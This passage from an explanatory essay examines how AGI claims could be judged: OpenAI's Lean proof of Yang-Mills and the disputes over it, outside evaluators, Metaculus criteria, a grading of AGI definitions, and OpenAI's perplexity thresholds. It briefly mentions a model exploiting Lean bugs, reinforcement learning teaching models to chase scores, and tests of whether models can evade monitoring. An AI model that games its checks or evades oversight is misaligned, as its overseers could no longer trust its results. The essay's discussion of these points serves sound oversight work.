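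The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone using the proof to judge how clever the model is. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model's achievement may owe more to persistence than to new ideas, and readers who didn't know about Balaban's work would overestimate its originality.

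Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, raises a more serious objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official problem statement excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. Woit thinks OpenAI proved only weak existence, and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem was therefore extremely misleading. But Witten, who wrote the problem statement with Arthur Jaffe, calls the proof a "very important milestone", and Jaffe sat on the committee that accepted it. Woit is objecting to OpenAI's description of the theorem, so he could be right even if all the code is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it decides.

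Besides this theorem, OpenAI had said that its models had constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. The committee released that material on 25 November, before it had finished assessing it. Readers of the original announcement could easily have assumed that the experts were vouching for all of it.

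Until that release, almost nobody else could examine the proof. OpenAI itself had brought in the committee, which kept the written proof private while it worked. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, also by Woit, even the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication. Douglas and colleagues still think a short check before release is useful, but conceded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it.

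Lean proofs can mislead in other ways. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no code. AI-written code needs extra tests, because Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantees and a model might exploit another. In many cases, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

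A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

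Anyone with the code and enough expertise can look for these problems without relying on OpenAI's word, so the Yang–Mills proof is far better evidence than a declaration.

A million lines of checked Lean proofs are evidence of mathematical ability, but they don't show whether the same model could run a small shop or remember a customer from last week. People would need evidence from many kinds of work to show that a system is general, and much of it would depend on human judgement because few kinds of work are as easy to check as mathematics.

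### Who could act as judge

Some government staff could already judge such a claim, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to pay for much more testing outside the companies, with new questions every month and test sets that developers never see.

These institutes have no shares to sell, but they mainly look for dangers such as hacking, not for generality. Governments also have interests of their own. They might want their country's companies to seem ahead of foreign rivals, or want to play down a system that could put millions of voters out of work. The US review of Astra did little to make Brockman's claim credible, because the public didn't learn what the reviewers found.

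Independent evaluators are limited in a different way, because they can see and publish only what companies allow. When METR studied Anthropic in 2026, it kept the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was missing. It then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

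METR was still uncertain after seeing everything. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Even an evaluator with full access might have to say that it didn't know whether a system was AGI.

Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Using several organisations is an improvement because a single evaluator might worry about losing its access if it published something embarrassing, but a company would find it harder to remove three that had separately reached the same conclusion.

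An international panel would be slower but might persuade more countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI to assess existing research. The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 1995 it said that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, and by 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal. An AI panel could report growing confidence in the same way, without having to name the day artificial general intelligence arrived. But it couldn't say much about an unreleased model that no outside researcher had studied.

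### The small print of a forecasting question

People who bet on the future or make forecasts for a public score need to know exactly when a prediction has come true. The forecasting site Metaculus has a well-known question about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Its written rules for deciding this are much more specific than anything Brockman or Jensen Huang offered.

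Under these rules, the system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can exchange text, images and sound. The judges must ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. This is much harder than the five-minute chats that GPT-4.5 passed. However, the rules require the system to pass "reliably" while accepting a single demonstration, and Metaculus staff decide whether the test was well designed.

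The system also has to control a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions. A system that works only on a computer would fail this requirement, even if it were very good at intellectual tasks such as proving theorems. Many recent definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, so this requirement alone could delay the arrival date by years.

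The third requirement is a score of at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The minimum for each subject prevents a good average from masking a weak one. But researchers who rechecked the exam in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so a system that gave only correct answers could fail. The questions have also been public since 2020, so models may have been trained on them.

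Next, the system must solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems, with one attempt at each. Language models could solve hardly any of these problems when the benchmark came out in 2021. The problems are now far easier than the programming that AI does at the leading companies, so this requirement no longer excludes many systems.

The rules also require one unified system to do all of this, so a bundle of specialist programs doesn't count. The system should be able to explain its answers or describe its progress as it builds the car. Today's language models often hand part of their work to other software, and it isn't obvious whether a model that does this would count as one system.

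Metaculus accepts three kinds of proof that a system qualifies. Someone can demonstrate it, a panel made up of the question's author and two experts the author chooses can vote for it, or the developers can make a confident and credible statement that their system meets the requirements. With the third option, forecasters may have to decide whether to believe a company, which the rules were supposed to avoid. Such a statement is still better than an ordinary declaration that AGI has arrived, because it is easier to check. If a company said its robot could build the model Ferrari, reporters could ask to watch, and the company would be embarrassed if the robot failed.

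The arrival date is the day the developer or someone else first publicly describes the qualifying system. A company could therefore have AGI for a year before that date.

The rules make the forecast usable, but they leave out much of what people mean by general intelligence, including learning a new job over several months. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus' definitions of AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even when the definition includes robots. They also point out that no AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so nobody knows how much to trust the forecasters.

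### Grading the definitions

Metaculus chose one definition and wrote rules for it. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposed a way to grade the definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* scores each one high, partial or low on five criteria. The scores measure how well a definition would settle a public dispute, so a definition could describe intelligence well and still score badly.

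The definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is based on economically valuable work, scores "partial" on everything:

| Criterion | What a high score requires | Why the Charter falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test that others could repeat | It is unclear which jobs count, or whether AI must actually be doing them |
| Generality | A range of tasks fixed before testing, or success on unfamiliar ones | Whoever applies it can choose the occupations |
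| Autonomy | A clear rule on how independent the system must be | "Highly autonomous" comes with no condition anyone could check |
| Comparison | An exact standard to beat | It doesn't specify the workers' skill, their cost or the quality of their work |
| Stability | A record of changes, so that old results still make sense | Jobs change, and there is no procedure for updating the comparison |

A separate, unscored audit covers who controls the definition. OpenAI wrote the Charter and has an interest in the definition, since it can gain from AGI arriving (by raising money) or from AGI staying in the future (by avoiding regulation). The Charter doesn't appoint anyone to certify AGI, outsiders have no way to appeal, and OpenAI can revise the definition internally. Aguilera Briones notes that having an interest in a definition doesn't make it wrong.

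The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from François Chollet score best, each with three high ratings and two partial ones. But a good definition doesn't help much if nobody applies it to new models.

Aguilera Briones then examines the common argument that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. The Hendrycks definition also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires a system to match that adult across all ten domains. The same system can pass if someone picks the tasks and fail the full set of tests. The argument sounds stronger than it is because matching a well-educated adult sounds demanding, but being able to choose the tasks makes the standard easy to meet.

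Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, graded them and judged how well the method worked, and admits that this isn't independent validation. Other people might grade the definitions differently, especially since "partial" covers gaps from small to very large. The method is most useful as a list of questions to ask when someone announces AGI, but it can't provide a judge whom everyone accepts.

### When an authority chooses the word

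Some disputes about words end when an authority decides them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though nothing about Pluto itself had changed. Most people accepted the decision because they had no better authority on planets and very little money depended on it.

Governments can do something similar by passing laws. A California law signed in September 2025 defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is precise, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"). A developer could therefore advance the field with a model that the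 law doesn't call "frontier".

A government could also change how a word is used without setting any standard. If a president ordered officials to call all AI "superintelligence", they could comply immediately, and the label would cover even a chatbot that helps people renew a driving licence. Researchers would then need another word for AI that far exceeds the best humans. Worse, people who heard officials use the term might reasonably think that someone had tested these systems and found that the term fit.

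The United States has a good model for declaring events that have no clear boundaries. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, decides when American recessions begin and end. It looks at several measures, follows no fixed formula and takes its time, announcing only in September 2010 that a recession had ended in June 2009. People mostly accept its dates because it has a long record and gains nothing from choosing one month over another.

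A committee like this could date the arrival of AGI in retrospect, which is roughly what Brockman suggested people might do with Astra. It would have a harder job than the economists, who broadly agree on what a recession is. Its decision would also come too late to help anyone prepare.

### Tracking specific abilities instead

People who need to prepare may do better to watch for particular abilities than for the arrival of AGI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI itself has abandoned the idea of AGI as a single dramatic moment and now describes it as a continuous process.

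OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already works this way for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 because its hacking ability might be critical.

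On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. It calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

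OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on "perplexity", together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

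A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses this formula, the probability its models typically gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%. That seems a small change for models that went from writing passable essays to solving famous problems in mathematics.

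In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that better prediction drives most other advances in AI. If so, a company could use perplexity to predict that a model will be more capable before anyone knows exactly what it could do. A member of METR's staff argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that perplexity should also be a better guide than the amount of computing, which the California law uses, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

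The main objection is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and carry out tasks, and this can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published figures with scores on a general index of capability. IT之家 gives the results:

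| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want.

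Pachocki had already conceded part of this. Mint's *Explained* lists his caveats, including that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning and that companies test their models on different collections of text. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that score, so evenly spaced thresholds would become steadily less cautious.

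Kaplan's table shows that OpenAI's plan would have to rely heavily on tests other than perplexity, and OpenAI hasn't specified those tests. The table doesn't refute the whole plan, because OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone. Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify its perplexity figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence").

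Perplexity also can't show how smart AI is "relative to people", which OpenAI's first principle requires. People are worse at predicting the next token than even some small, old language models that nobody would call intelligent. Somebody would still have to decide which people and tasks to use for the comparison, and that is what made AGI so hard to define.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan has a more specific aim, which is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. IT之家 reports that he would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based at the company. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

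These measures are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but people can disagree about them too. For example, Anthropic's public statements and METR's review differed on whether the pace of the company's research had doubled.
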